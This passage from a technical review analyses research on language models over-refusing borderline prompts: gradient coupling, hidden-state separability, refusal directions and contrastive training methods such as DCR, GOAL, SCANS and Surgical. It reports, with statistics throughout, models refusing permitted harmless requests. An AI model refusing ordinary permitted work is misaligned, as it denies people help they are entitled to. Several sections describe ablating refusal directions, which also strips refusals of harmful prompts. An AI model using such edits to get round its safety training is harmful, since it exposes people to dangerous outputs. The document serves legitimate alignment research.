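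Computing $\mathcal{K}$ exactly is impossible for models of this size. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and 7 billion weights, the gradients for one prompt would take up about $10^{15}$ numbers. Lu and colleagues therefore estimated a small part of the table:

1. At the end of each prompt, they selected the tokens with the highest scores.
2. For one selected token on $x$, they computed the gradient $w$ of its score. To save memory, they used only some of the weights, such as those in the last few layers and the output layer.
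3. They shifted the weights slightly along $w$ in both directions, to $\theta + 0.001w$ and $\theta - 0.001w$, and computed the scores on $x'$ each time.
4. They divided the difference between the two sets of scores by 0.002, which gives one column of the table, and repeated the process for the other selected tokens.

To get a single number, they took the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then divided the norm for $x'$ and $x$ by the norm for $x'$ with itself:

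$$\frac{\|\mathcal{K}^t(x', x)\|_F}{\|\mathcal{K}^t(x', x')\|_F}$$

The norm can't be negative, so it discards the direction of the influence. In the two-weight model, the questions about Python and hurricanes have inner products of 0.25 and −0.25 with the training prompt. Training raises refusal on the Python question and lowers it on the hurricane question, but the norm is the same for both. A high norm therefore shows that training on harmful prompts can strongly affect borderline ones, but the effect could be more refusal or less. The direction has to be read from the refusal rates, which did rise.

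The division creates another difficulty, because the result depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. Suppose that the gradient on $x'$ is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient on $x$ is $(3, 4)$. Their inner product is 3, and the inner product of $(1, 0)$ with itself is 1, so the result is 3. Swapping the prompts changes the denominator to 25 and the result to 0.12, although the cosine similarity is 0.6 in both cases. Differences between classes could therefore partly reflect differences in gradient length.

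This might help to explain the odd result that borderline prompts were more strongly coupled to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other. Lu and colleagues suggest that pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, may be responsible. Taken at face value, the result means that the 20,000 answered instructions in the training data should also have strongly influenced borderline prompts. But a model that already answers ordinary instructions has a small gap $\mathcal{G}$ on them, so those examples may have pushed the model only weakly towards answering. Either way, coupling alone does not predict how often a model will refuse.

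The estimate also depends on which tokens it includes. When a model is about to answer a question, its highest-scoring tokens may not include any refusal tokens, and the estimate would then mostly describe how other tokens affect each other. A signed measure restricted to refusal tokens would test the theory better.

### Gradients towards refusal and towards answers

Chen and colleagues compared complete training gradients, calculated from both the prompt and the desired response. They used 1,200 harmful, 1,200 ordinary and 1,200 borderline prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta chat model that had already had safety training. The desired response was a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for the others. They also computed a second gradient for each borderline prompt, with a refusal as the response. This gives the direction the weights would move if the model were learning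 to refuse that prompt.

The gradients of harmful prompts resembled each other closely, and were more similar to the gradients of borderline prompts than to those of ordinary ones. On borderline prompts, they matched the gradient for refusing better than the gradient for answering helpfully. A training step that teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts should therefore tend to favour refusal over answering on borderline prompts too. Some of this similarity is expected, since gradients that promote refusals involve much the same words.

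The harmful gradients also lay mostly in a few directions. Chen and colleagues measured this with *singular value decomposition*, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors. If $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the $j$-th strongest direction and there are $r$ directions in total, the share of the gradients' total squared length in the top $k$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$$

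If 200 gradients were spread evenly over 200 directions, the top ten would hold 5% of the total. Repetitive refusal wording could produce a much higher share even if the prompts had nothing in common. To check this, the researchers paired 200 ordinary prompts with the same 200 refusals that they had used for 200 harmful prompts. They also computed the share after subtracting each group's average gradient, which removes any single push that all its members have in common:

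| Prompts and responses | Share in top ten directions | Share after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Ordinary prompts with refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Ordinary prompts with helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals raised the share from 29% to 57%, so the wording of the responses strongly affects it. The share was even higher for harmful prompts, and the researchers attribute the remaining difference to an interaction between harmful prompts and refusals.

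That conclusion is plausible, but the control doesn't rule out other explanations. Each harmful prompt had a refusal written for it, while the ordinary prompts received refusals at random, and these mismatched pairs could produce more varied gradients. The harmful prompts may also have been more alike than the ordinary ones. Pairing the harmful prompts with helpful answers would have helped separate the effects of the prompts and the refusals. The control also included no borderline prompts, so it doesn't show how much of their similarity to harmful prompts comes from the wording of refusals.

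### Proposition 1

Chen and colleagues turn the comparison of gradients into a formal condition for spillover. For a borderline prompt $x_i$ with a helpful answer $y_i$ and a refusal $y'_i$, they define the *refusal preference margin*

$$m_i(\theta) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y'_i \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

This is positive when the model gives the refusal a higher probability than the answer. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients of the training loss on $x_i$ for the refusal and the answer, and let $\bar{g}$ be the average gradient on harmful prompts. A training step along $-\bar{g}$ changes the margin by

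$$m_i(\theta - \eta \bar{g}) - m_i(\theta) = \eta \, (g_{\text{ref}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar{g} + \mathcal{O}(\eta^2)$$

The researchers call the space spanned by the top ten directions of the harmful gradients the *refusal subspace*. They split the inner product into a part $A$ from inside this subspace and a part $R$ from outside it. Under Proposition 1, the step increases the margin if $A > |R|$ and the learning rate is small enough.

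The margin increases to first order whenever $A + R$ is positive, and the condition $A > |R|$ guarantees this. For example, if $A = 3$ and $R = -1$, the sum is 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the margin also increases when $A = 1$ and $R = 2$, which don't meet it. How often real prompts meet the condition has to be measured.

Chen and colleagues checked this on Gemma-7B-it and two sizes of Llama-2 chat model, using 200 harmful and 200 borderline prompts held out of the training data. Between 70.3% and 83.7% of the borderline prompts met the condition after each of five passes through the training data. The refusal subspace contained 82% to 89% of the squared length of the average harmful gradient, so the researchers argue that $R$ should be relatively small. But the median ratio of $A$ to $|R|$ was only 1.16 to 1.25, which means the part outside the subspace was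 typically about 80% to 86% as large as the part inside.

They also took an actual step along the average harmful gradient and compared the change in each prompt's margin with the prediction. This is a direct causal test because only the step changes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.37 for Gemma and 0.24 and 0.35 for the two Llama models. It should be close to 1 for a small enough step measured precisely. Either the usual learning rate was too large for the first-order approximation to work well, or numerical error was larger than many of the small changes. The theory thus predicts some of the variation between prompts but leaves most of it unexplained. The correlation also doesn't show how often the margin rose or by how much, which are the most relevant results.

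Proposition 1 covers only the part of a training step that comes from harmful prompts. The training data also contained 100 borderline prompts with helpful answers, which push the model away from refusal. After ordinary fine-tuning on the full mixture, the average margin on new borderline prompts fell from 0.215 to −0.093 in the smaller Llama model, and it fell similarly in the other two models. The harmful prompts may have pushed these models towards refusal throughout, but the answered examples had a larger effect.

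### Changing the training data and the updates

To test whether harmful examples cause refusals of borderline prompts, Chen and colleagues reduced the weight of those examples in the training loss. They kept everything else the same and used Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Weight of harmful examples | Compliance, OR-Bench hard subset | Compliance, OKTest | Compliance, CoCoNot | Safe responses, JailbreakBench |
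|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 66.0% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 67.6% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 91% |
| 0.50 | 68.6% | 96.7% | 90.5% | 86% |

JailbreakBench is a set of 100 harmful requests. Halving the weight raised compliance by 2 to 4 points on the sets in the table, by 1 point on PHTest and not at all on XSTest. This is causal evidence that training on harmful prompts makes the model refuse some borderline ones. However, the effect was small, and any theory in which refusal spreads between similar prompts would predict it.

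Another experiment tested whether the directions of the gradients matter. During training, the researchers removed the part of each borderline prompt's update that lay in the refusal subspace, as GOAL also does. Compliance on OR-Bench's hard subset rose from 66.0% to 72.0%. When they instead removed the top ten directions of ordinary prompts' gradients, compliance fell to 51.2%, and when they removed ten random directions, it fell to 59.7%.

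Removing ten random directions from updates lowered compliance on all five sets of borderline prompts by 2.4 to 6.4 points, more than four times the standard deviation between repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning. This is puzzling, because ten random directions among millions of trainable numbers should contain almost none of an update. Until someone explains the drop, the comparison with random directions is weak evidence that the refusal subspace is special. Chen and colleagues also say that their analysis does not show gradient coupling to be the only cause of over-refusal.

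The contrastive stage of DCR directly alters coupling. After this stage, Lu and colleagues measured much lower coupling between harmful and borderline prompts, while coupling between the other classes changed only slightly. Refusal training then produced fewer refusals of borderline prompts. This supports the gradient account, although the contrastive stage changes the model's hidden states in ways that could reduce refusals through another mechanism.

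According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, models over-refuse because training links refusal to any verbal cue that recurs in harmful prompts, even a harmless one. This is compatible with the gradient account. The first entry in the two-weight model is such a cue, and prompts that contain it are coupled because they use the same weight. The keyword experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* is good causal evidence that shared wording matters, because moving the refusals to prompts with a different keyword changed which harmless lookalikes the model refused.

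Lu and colleagues trace the similarity between harmful and borderline prompts to pre-training, whereas the emphasis in the trigger account is on cues in the refusal data. A more precise test of the gradient account would be to measure signed coupling before refusal training and check whether it predicts which borderline prompts the model later refuses. Lu and colleagues compared only averages for whole classes. Chen and colleagues related gradients on individual borderline prompts to the results of complete training runs, and found rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.33. But they compared the refusal and helpful gradients of the same prompt, and they tried to predict how far removing the refusal subspace from training updates lowered the prompt's margin, rather than whether the model refused it.

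## Do hidden states already tell the classes apart?

A contrastive loss pushes the hidden states of harmful and borderline prompts apart. How much it can add depends on how far apart they already are, and published findings on this conflict. Lu and colleagues used an algorithm to sort hidden states into two groups, which matched the true classes for fewer than 76% of prompts at every layer. Dabas and colleagues found a plane that perfectly separates refused prompts from answered ones. Chen and colleagues found that harmful and borderline prompts were separate at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat but increasingly mixed in deeper layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found borderline prompts at the boundary between ordinary and harmful ones, overlapping with the harmful ones.

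Much of the conflict arises because the researchers tested different things. Suppose that hidden states had only three entries (the numbers are invented):

| Prompts | Topic | Alarming wording | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 or −5 | 2 | 1 |
| Borderline | 5 or −5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 5 or −5 | 0 | 0 |

A clustering algorithm run on the harmful and borderline prompts would split them by topic, because the topic entry varies most, and each cluster would contain half of each class. A classifier trained on labelled examples could still separate the classes perfectly using the third entry. If the model refused every prompt with a wording entry above 1, it would refuse both classes without using the third entry. So classes may be separable even if they don't form clusters, and a model may ignore a difference that a classifier can find.

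### Clusters and plots

Lu and colleagues split XSTest prompts into two groups using *k-means*, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to its group's average. They then matched groups to classes to give the higher accuracy. This matching guarantees at least 50%, so a best score of nearly 76% would be moderate. They conclude that the classes are inherently difficult to separate using hidden states. But k-means does not use the labels, so the result shows only that class is not the main way these hidden states differ. This is unsurprising because XSTest's harmful prompts are minimal rewrites of harmless ones. The models had also already been through refusal training, so the figure does not describe the hidden states that DCR starts from.

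The *silhouette score* measures how well a given grouping fits. If a prompt's average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 5$, the score is 0.2. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

Dabas and colleagues scored how well each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The average score was 0.47 in the first ten layers, 0.64 in layers 10 to 20 and 0.59 after that. Layer 13 scored 0.72. Before scoring, they reduced the hidden states to two dimensions with t-SNE, a plotting method that keeps close neighbours together but can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing layers than for judging distances in the full space. They also don't cover borderline prompts, which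 another layer may separate from harmful ones better than layer 13 does.

Chen and colleagues did include borderline prompts. They plotted 300 prompts from each class using *principal component analysis* (PCA), which shows the directions in which the points vary most. Harmful and borderline prompts looked separate at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 14 of the 13B version, and overlapped more in later layers. The researchers judged this by eye, without computing a score. Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may also be far apart in one of the thousands of directions it leaves out. In Zhang and colleagues' final-layer plot of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the two directions account for only 47% of the variation.

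Visible separation can mislead too. Chen and colleagues took their harmful prompts from three datasets and their borderline prompts from two others, so some of the gap at layer 13 could reflect differences in style between the datasets. XSTest controls for this better, which may partly explain its less favourable result.

Dabas and colleagues also plotted the hidden states at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found borderline prompts between the ordinary and harmful clusters. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' plots, because a group can lie between two others without overlapping either.

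### Trained classifiers

The perfect plane is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each hidden state has 4,096 entries, and a plane in that many dimensions can perfectly separate up to 4,097 points however they are labelled, unless the points are specially arranged. A perfect fit to a few hundred prompts would therefore mean little without a test on new prompts, and Dabas and colleagues do not report such a test. They present their linear model of refusal as an aid to intuition and say that they can't fully verify it.

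Their labels also record whether the model refused, not whether the prompt was harmful, so a borderline prompt that the model wrongly refuses belongs on the same side of the plane as a harmful one. The plane may show that the hidden state predicts the model's response, but it can't show that the model distinguishes the two classes.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 100 ordinary and 100 harmful prompts. The classifiers separated the two classes well but classified 100 borderline prompts from OR-Bench much like harmful ones. The researchers conclude that models struggle to tell borderline prompts from harmful ones.

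The three-entry example shows why this doesn't follow. A simple classifier for ordinary and harmful prompts would double the wording entry, add the intent entry and label any total above 2.5 as harmful. Harmful prompts score 5 and ordinary ones 0. Borderline prompts score 4, so the classifier labels them harmful, even though the intent entry perfectly separates them from harmful prompts. Its training data contained no harmless prompts with alarming wording, so it could separate the training classes without relying on intent alone. To test their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to train a classifier on borderline and harmful prompts.

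Maskey and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states of wrongly refused and rightly refused prompts, and it was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They warn that it may have picked up surface wording, because the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets with different vocabulary. High accuracy at the first layer makes this likely, because the model has done very little processing by then.

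*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the best control for wording. It uses 213 sets of four prompts built from shared templates, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number. In each set, one prompt asks for something unsafe and another asks for something the model can't know, such as a detail about a fictional person. The other two are a harmless version of the first and an answerable version of the second, each differing by a minimal edit. Using hidden states from six models, classifiers separated the unsafe prompts from their harmless versions with 82% to 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The shared templates can't explain this accuracy, so the hidden states contain information about the difference between unsafe and harmless prompts.

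However, Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused the unsafe prompt and answered its counterpart. The classifier could therefore have detected the coming refusal instead of the harm, and the selection excludes the prompts that models wrongly refuse. A convincing test would compare harmful and borderline prompts when the model refuses both, as Maskey and colleagues did, and match their wording as closely as Son and colleagues did.

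### Whether the model uses the difference

To find out whether a difference in hidden states affects refusal, researchers have to change the hidden states. For each borderline prompt that the model refused, Dabas and colleagues subtracted increasing multiples of the refusal direction at layer 13 until the model answered. Prompts further along the direction needed larger changes, with a correlation of 0.63. A prompt's position along the direction therefore influences the response, though it explains only about 40% of the variation in the change required. But the experiment doesn't show that anything specific to harmful intent determines that position, because alarming wording could move a borderline prompt just as far.

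Zhang and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which converts the hidden state at each layer directly into token predictions. Ordinary prompts produced words such as "sure" and "glad", harmful ones produced "sorry" and "unfortunately", and borderline ones produced a mixture. This result is consistent with the hidden states of borderline prompts lying between those of the other two classes, but it doesn't show what causes a refusal.

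Chen and colleagues suggest that the model at first retains the information that distinguishes borderline from harmful prompts, then grows more conservative in deeper layers, where the classes overlap. The overlap could instead result from refusal. Later layers prepare the response, so prompts that lead to the same apology should end up with similar hidden states. In the researchers' own tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused about 74% of borderline prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and 45% of those from PHTest, the two collections that supplied the plotted prompts. Plotting the refused and answered borderline prompts separately would help decide between the two explanations.

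### Over-refusal by task

Maskey and colleagues argue that refusals of harmful prompts share one direction, while the direction for over-refusal depends on the task. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, answering questions from supplied text, decryption and rephrasing. Refusing to translate an alarming sentence, for example, counts as over-refusal.

The hidden states clustered mainly by task. The silhouette score for task was 0.45 at layer 12, so a prompt was typically about 80% further from the nearest other task than from its own. Within a task, the score for refused versus answered prompts peaked at 0.17, in a later layer, so a prompt was only about 20% further from the other group than from its own. Wrongly refused prompts therefore stayed among the answered prompts for the same task instead of gathering near the refused harmful ones.

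The cosine similarity between the directions for over-refusal and harmful refusal peaked at about 0.41, at layer 17. The researchers call this partial overlap, but that may overstate it. They computed both directions by subtracting the mean of the same answered prompts, which tends to make the directions similar. If the three group means were equally far apart, the cosine would be 0.5.

The difference matters when correcting over-refusal. Removing the harmful-refusal direction from the hidden states reduced wrongful refusals from 55% to 25%, but also cut refusals of harmful prompts from 65% to 20%. A method that adjusts hidden states separately for each task eliminated wrongful refusals and left refusals of harmful prompts at 30%. This is better on both measures, but the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals.

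The evidence for task-dependence is thin. All 48 wrongful refusals in the main experiment came from sentiment analysis and translation, so the comparison between tasks is really a comparison of two. The researchers later extended the test to twelve tasks and 233 wrongful refusals, of which 155 came from identifying keywords. They also measured how much of the variation among task-specific directions a single direction could capture:

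| Model | Harmful refusal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Only Llama shows a large difference. In the same comparison, the directions for harmful refusal and over-refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. The researchers describe the over-refusal finding as established on Llama and weaker elsewhere.

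For a model like Llama, a contrastive loss that pulls all borderline prompts together would also pull different tasks together, which could damage information the model needs. Comparing harmful and borderline prompts within the same task would avoid this, and would also prevent training from using differences between tasks as a shortcut for separating the classes.

### Several directions with similar effects

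*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 refusal directions from categories that range from hate speech to incomplete requests. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly orthogonal. Most of the directions share a pool of harmless prompts, so values around 0.5 aren't evidence that two categories are specially related.

Despite these differences, adding any of the directions to the hidden states had almost the same effect. The test used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on the prompts it should refuse and 93% on those it should answer. Steering this strong would hide most differences, since the model refuses nearly everything, but the two rates also rose together at weaker settings.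 The directions did change how the model refused. For instance, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human.

Removing directions showed more of a difference. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals of harmful prompts, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1%. The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents each hidden state with a few features from a large dictionary. Some features appeared across the categories, and others in only one or a few. The directions seem to combine a shared component with others that affect the style or subject of the refusal.

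A loss that only moves harmful prompts along a refusal direction could therefore strengthen refusal in general. To confine refusal, the loss also needs to hold neighbouring prompts in place or move them in the opposite direction.

Son and colleagues found a similar core shared by refusals on safety grounds and refusals for lack of knowledge. They compared each kind of refused prompt with its own matched counterparts, so a shared comparison pool doesn't inflate the similarity. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the layers. A classifier trained on the safety prompts was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but one trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts.

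The two kinds of refusal diverged sharply only in the last layers, where the logit lens linked safety refusals to words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues infer that the decision to refuse comes before the reason for it. If so, safety training that strengthens this shared first step could also make the model refuse factual questions it used to answer.

This account poses a problem for confining refusal to one category. A training loss applied to the middle layers would affect computation that different refusals share, while one applied to the last layers might change only the stated reason, after the refusal is determined. However, the experiments compared refusals made for safety with refusals made for lack of knowledge, and refusals of different kinds of harmful prompts may diverge in earlier layers.

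### Choosing a layer

Most of these results favour the middle layers, but few researchers have tested this choice by training. Lu and colleagues applied their contrastive loss at layer 13 of the Qwen models and layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, and lacked the computing power to try other layers. They reasoned that a loss at a very early layer would hardly reduce the coupling between classes, and that one at a very late layer would change so many weights that it could harm the model's general ability.

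Dabas and colleagues compared layers using their training method, ACTOR. It raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average compliance on borderline prompts from 61.5% to 90.7% when applied at layer 13, but left it at 61.2% at layer 5 and 61.6% at layer 25. This strongly supports layer 13, although ACTOR works well only within a narrow range of settings for the size of the shift, and the researchers don't report adjusting that setting for each layer.

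Chen and colleagues chose a block of layers by rule. At each layer $l$, they computed the average cosine similarity between pairs of ordinary prompts, pairs of harmful prompts and mixed pairs, and combined them into a gap:

$$g(l) = \frac{\rho_{\text{ordinary}}(l) + \rho_{\text{harmful}}(l)}{2} - \rho_{\text{mixed}}(l)$$

They then took the block, about a third of the model, over which this gap grew most. The rule finds where the model begins to separate ordinary from harmful prompts, and deliberately ignores borderline ones because the model already misjudges them. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it selected layers 12 to 22. The researchers trained this block and several alternatives with GOAL and measured compliance on borderline prompts:

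| Layers trained | OR-Bench hard subset | OKTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 61.9% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 13 only | 53.4% | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| 12 to 22 | 77.0% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| 14 to 24 | 62.4% | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| 23 to 32 | 56.0% | 81.3% | 74.9% |
| All | 77.0% | 97.3% | 88.9% |

Training only the selected block worked about as well as training the whole model, with a third of the trainable weights. Training only layer 13, where the classes looked most distinct, gave the worst result, though one layer also has far fewer weights to adjust than eleven. Oddly, training layers 14 to 24 gave almost 15 points lower compliance on OR-Bench than training the selected block, even though the two blocks share nine of their eleven layers. Repeated runs would show whether layers 12 and 13 matter that much.

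ACTOR succeeded by training only layer 13, while GOAL failed when training the same layer of the same model. One likely reason is that ACTOR applies its loss to the hidden states at layer 13, whereas GOAL applies its contrastive loss to those at the final layer, which a change to layer 13 can affect only through the layers in between. Choosing where to measure the separation is therefore separate from choosing which weights to train, and a plot of where the classes look distinct is not enough to make either choice.

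## How does contrastive training before refusal training work?

DCR changes a model's hidden states before the model learns to refuse. Lu and colleagues reasoned that refusal spreads from harmful to borderline prompts during refusal training because the two classes are strongly coupled. Separating their hidden states beforehand should therefore limit refusal to harmful prompts. Their proof that separation weakens coupling depends on several assumptions, but experiments can test the method without relying on the proof.

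### The two stages

The first stage uses 250 borderline prompts, all from XSTest, and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The contrastive loss needs only the prompts and their class labels, not responses. Each training step works like this:

1. A sampler draws 32 prompts. It balances the classes, so a batch has about 16 of each even though there are twice as many harmful prompts.
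2. The model processes the prompts, and the training program records each prompt's hidden state at layer 13 in the Qwen models or layer 15 in Llama-3-8B.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair. Two prompts from the same class form a *positive pair*, and two from different classes form a *negative pair*.
4. It computes the contrastive loss, which falls as positive pairs become more similar and negative pairs less similar. To this it adds 0.001 times a language-modelling loss, which penalises the model for predicting text badly.
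5. It updates the weights up to the chosen layer and leaves the later layers frozen.

The contrastive loss depends only on the layers up to the chosen one, so it wouldn't change the later layers even if they weren't frozen. Freezing them matters only for the language-modelling term, which depends on the whole model. With the later layers frozen, training can keep that term low only if the earlier layers still produce hidden states that the later ones can use.

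Lu and colleagues made three passes through the data for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, and two for Qwen2.5-7B. Three passes over 750 prompts take about 70 steps. Contrastive training used less than a minute of GPU time on each model, whereas refusal training took 18 to 24 minutes. But on the two larger models, contrastive training needed more memory than refusal training, about 81 GB compared with 51 GB, because it updated full weight matrices while refusal training used LoRA.

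The second stage is ordinary refusal training on 20,000 instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts. The harmful prompts also come from HH-RLHF, but none appeared in the first stage, and GPT-4o wrote the safe responses. This stage contains no borderline prompts, so only the first stage or the ordinary instructions can keep the model from refusing them.

### The Circle loss

The contrastive loss comes from *Circle Loss* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced it for image recognition tasks such as face recognition. There, two pictures of the same person (a positive pair) should have similar vectors, and pictures of two different people (a negative pair) should not. Many earlier losses depended only on the difference between the similarities of positive and negative pairs, so they adjusted both equally strongly. If both pairs had a similarity of 0.8, such a loss would raise the positive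 pair's similarity, which was already high, as strongly as it lowered the negative pair's. Circle loss gives more weight to pairs whose similarity is further from its target.

For each prompt $i$ in a batch of $B$ prompts, let $\mathcal{P}(i)$ be the other prompts of its class and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ the prompts of the opposite class. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of prompts $i$ and $j$. Lu and colleagues give the loss as

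$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}(i)} e^{-\gamma\,\alpha_p (s_{ip} - \Delta_p)} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e^{\gamma\,\alpha_n (s_{in} - \Delta_n)}\Big)$$

with the weights

$$\alpha_p = [\Delta_p - s_{ip}]_+, \qquad \alpha_n = [s_{in} - \Delta_n]_+$$

The symbol $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with 0. The targets are $\Delta_p = 1 - m$ for positive pairs and $\Delta_n = m$ for negative ones. DCR uses a margin $m$ of 0.25 and a scale $\gamma$ of 16, so positive pairs should have a similarity of at least 0.75 and negative pairs at most 0.25.

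Take a harmful and a borderline prompt with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The weight is $0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65$, and the exponent is $16 \times 0.65 \times 0.65 = 6.76$, so the pair contributes $e^{6.76}$, or about 863, to the sum over negative pairs. At a similarity of 0.4, the exponent is only $16 \times 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.36$ and the contribution is about 1.4. The table also gives the values under the original weights, which differ from those in DCR's formula:

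| Cosine similarity of a negative pair | Weight, DCR | Contribution, DCR | Weight, original | Contribution, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 863 | 1.15 | 156,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 25.5 | 0.95 | 935 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The force on a pair is proportional to its contribution times its weight. For the same prompt $i$, DCR's loss therefore pushes about 2,600 times harder on a pair with similarity 0.9 than on one with similarity 0.4. If only one of a prompt's 16 negative pairs is still at 0.9, that pair receives nearly all the force. This suits the problem because the pairs the model represents most similarly are the most likely to cause spillover.

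When a pair's similarity falls to 0.25, its weight reaches 0 and the loss stops pushing the pair apart. A pair at or below 0.25 still adds 1 to the sum, because $e^0 = 1$, so the loss never reaches 0, but a slight change in the pair's similarity doesn't affect it. In a batch with 16 prompts of each class and every similarity at 0.9, the loss is $\log(1 + 15 \times 16 \times 863)$, or about 12.2. Once every pair meets its target, the loss is $\log(1 + 15 \times 16)$, or about 5.5, and only the language-modelling term still changes the model's weights. Before then, that term has little influence, since a language-modelling loss of 2 would add just 0.002 to the total.

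Sun and colleagues define the weights as $[1 + m - s_{ip}]_+$ and $[s_{in} + m]_+$. With these weights, the loss keeps pushing a negative pair apart after its similarity falls below 0.25, and stops only at −0.25. The difference could matter for spillover, because two hidden states with equal lengths and a cosine of 0.25 still have an inner product a quarter as large as if they pointed the same way. Lu and colleagues say they adopt the original loss, so their code may use the original weights. Chen and colleagues kept those weights in GOAL's contrastive loss.

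### The methods DCR competes with

The simplest alternative to DCR is refusal training without the contrastive stage. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) did this by adding between 100 and 2,000 harmful prompts with safe responses to 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred such examples made LLaMA-7B much safer without clearly reducing its general ability, but larger numbers made it refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. DCR's second stage uses the same method, so comparing the two isolates the effect of DCR's contrastive first stage.

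A second version adds borderline XSTest prompts, paired with answers, to the refusal-training data. This tests whether DCR's gains come from its contrastive loss or only from training on borderline prompts.

The other two competing methods, SCANS and Surgical, alter the hidden states of a model that has already learned to refuse. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) computes a refusal direction at each layer from 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts, then converts these directions into words to choose which layers to edit. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the middle layers gave words such as "cannot" and "rejected", while the early and late layers gave mostly unrelated fragments.

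SCANS then classifies each new prompt as harmful or harmless. It appends an agreeable opening such as "Sure" to the prompt and measures how the hidden state changes between the end of the prompt and the end of that opening. If the change resembles the average change for known harmful prompts, SCANS adds the refusal direction to the hidden states. Otherwise, it subtracts it. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut refusal of harmless XSTest prompts from 58% to 9.2%, but also cut refusal of harmful ones from 100% to 93.5%. If SCANS misclassifies a harmful prompt as harmless, it steers the model towards answering it.

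*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses no classifier. It computes a "true refusal vector" from harmful prompts and a "false refusal vector" from borderline prompts that the model tends to refuse, in both cases subtracting the mean hidden state of ordinary prompts. Removing the false refusal vector from Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states made the model answer every borderline test prompt from OR-Bench's hard subset, but it also raised compliance with harmful prompts from 2.3% to 46.1%. The two vectors overlap, so removing one removes part of the other.

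The solution is to subtract the overlap first. Suppose the true refusal vector is $(1, 0)$ and the false one is $(3, 4)$. Their inner product is 3, and subtracting $3 \times (1, 0)$ from the false one leaves $(0, 4)$, which is at right angles to the true one. Removing that direction from a hidden state of $(5, 2)$ gives $(5, 0)$, so the part related to true refusal stays at 5. With this correction, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 65.6% of the borderline prompts, up from 14.8%, while compliance with harmful prompts rose only to 3.1%. Subtracting only part of the overlap makes the model more permissive. Developers can also build the edit into the weights, so that it adds no computation when the model runs.

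Wang and colleagues compared two steering methods, SCANS and Surgical, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. SCANS answered more of the harmless XSTest prompts (91.8% against 85.2%), but it also answered 6.5% of the harmful ones, while Surgical answered none. They also report a much lower score for SCANS on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (40.5% against 47.2%). They copied the SCANS figures from the original SCANS paper, so some of that gap may come from differences in testing. When Lu and colleagues ran SCANS themselves, it lowered the MMLU score by no more than one point.

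### Results on three models

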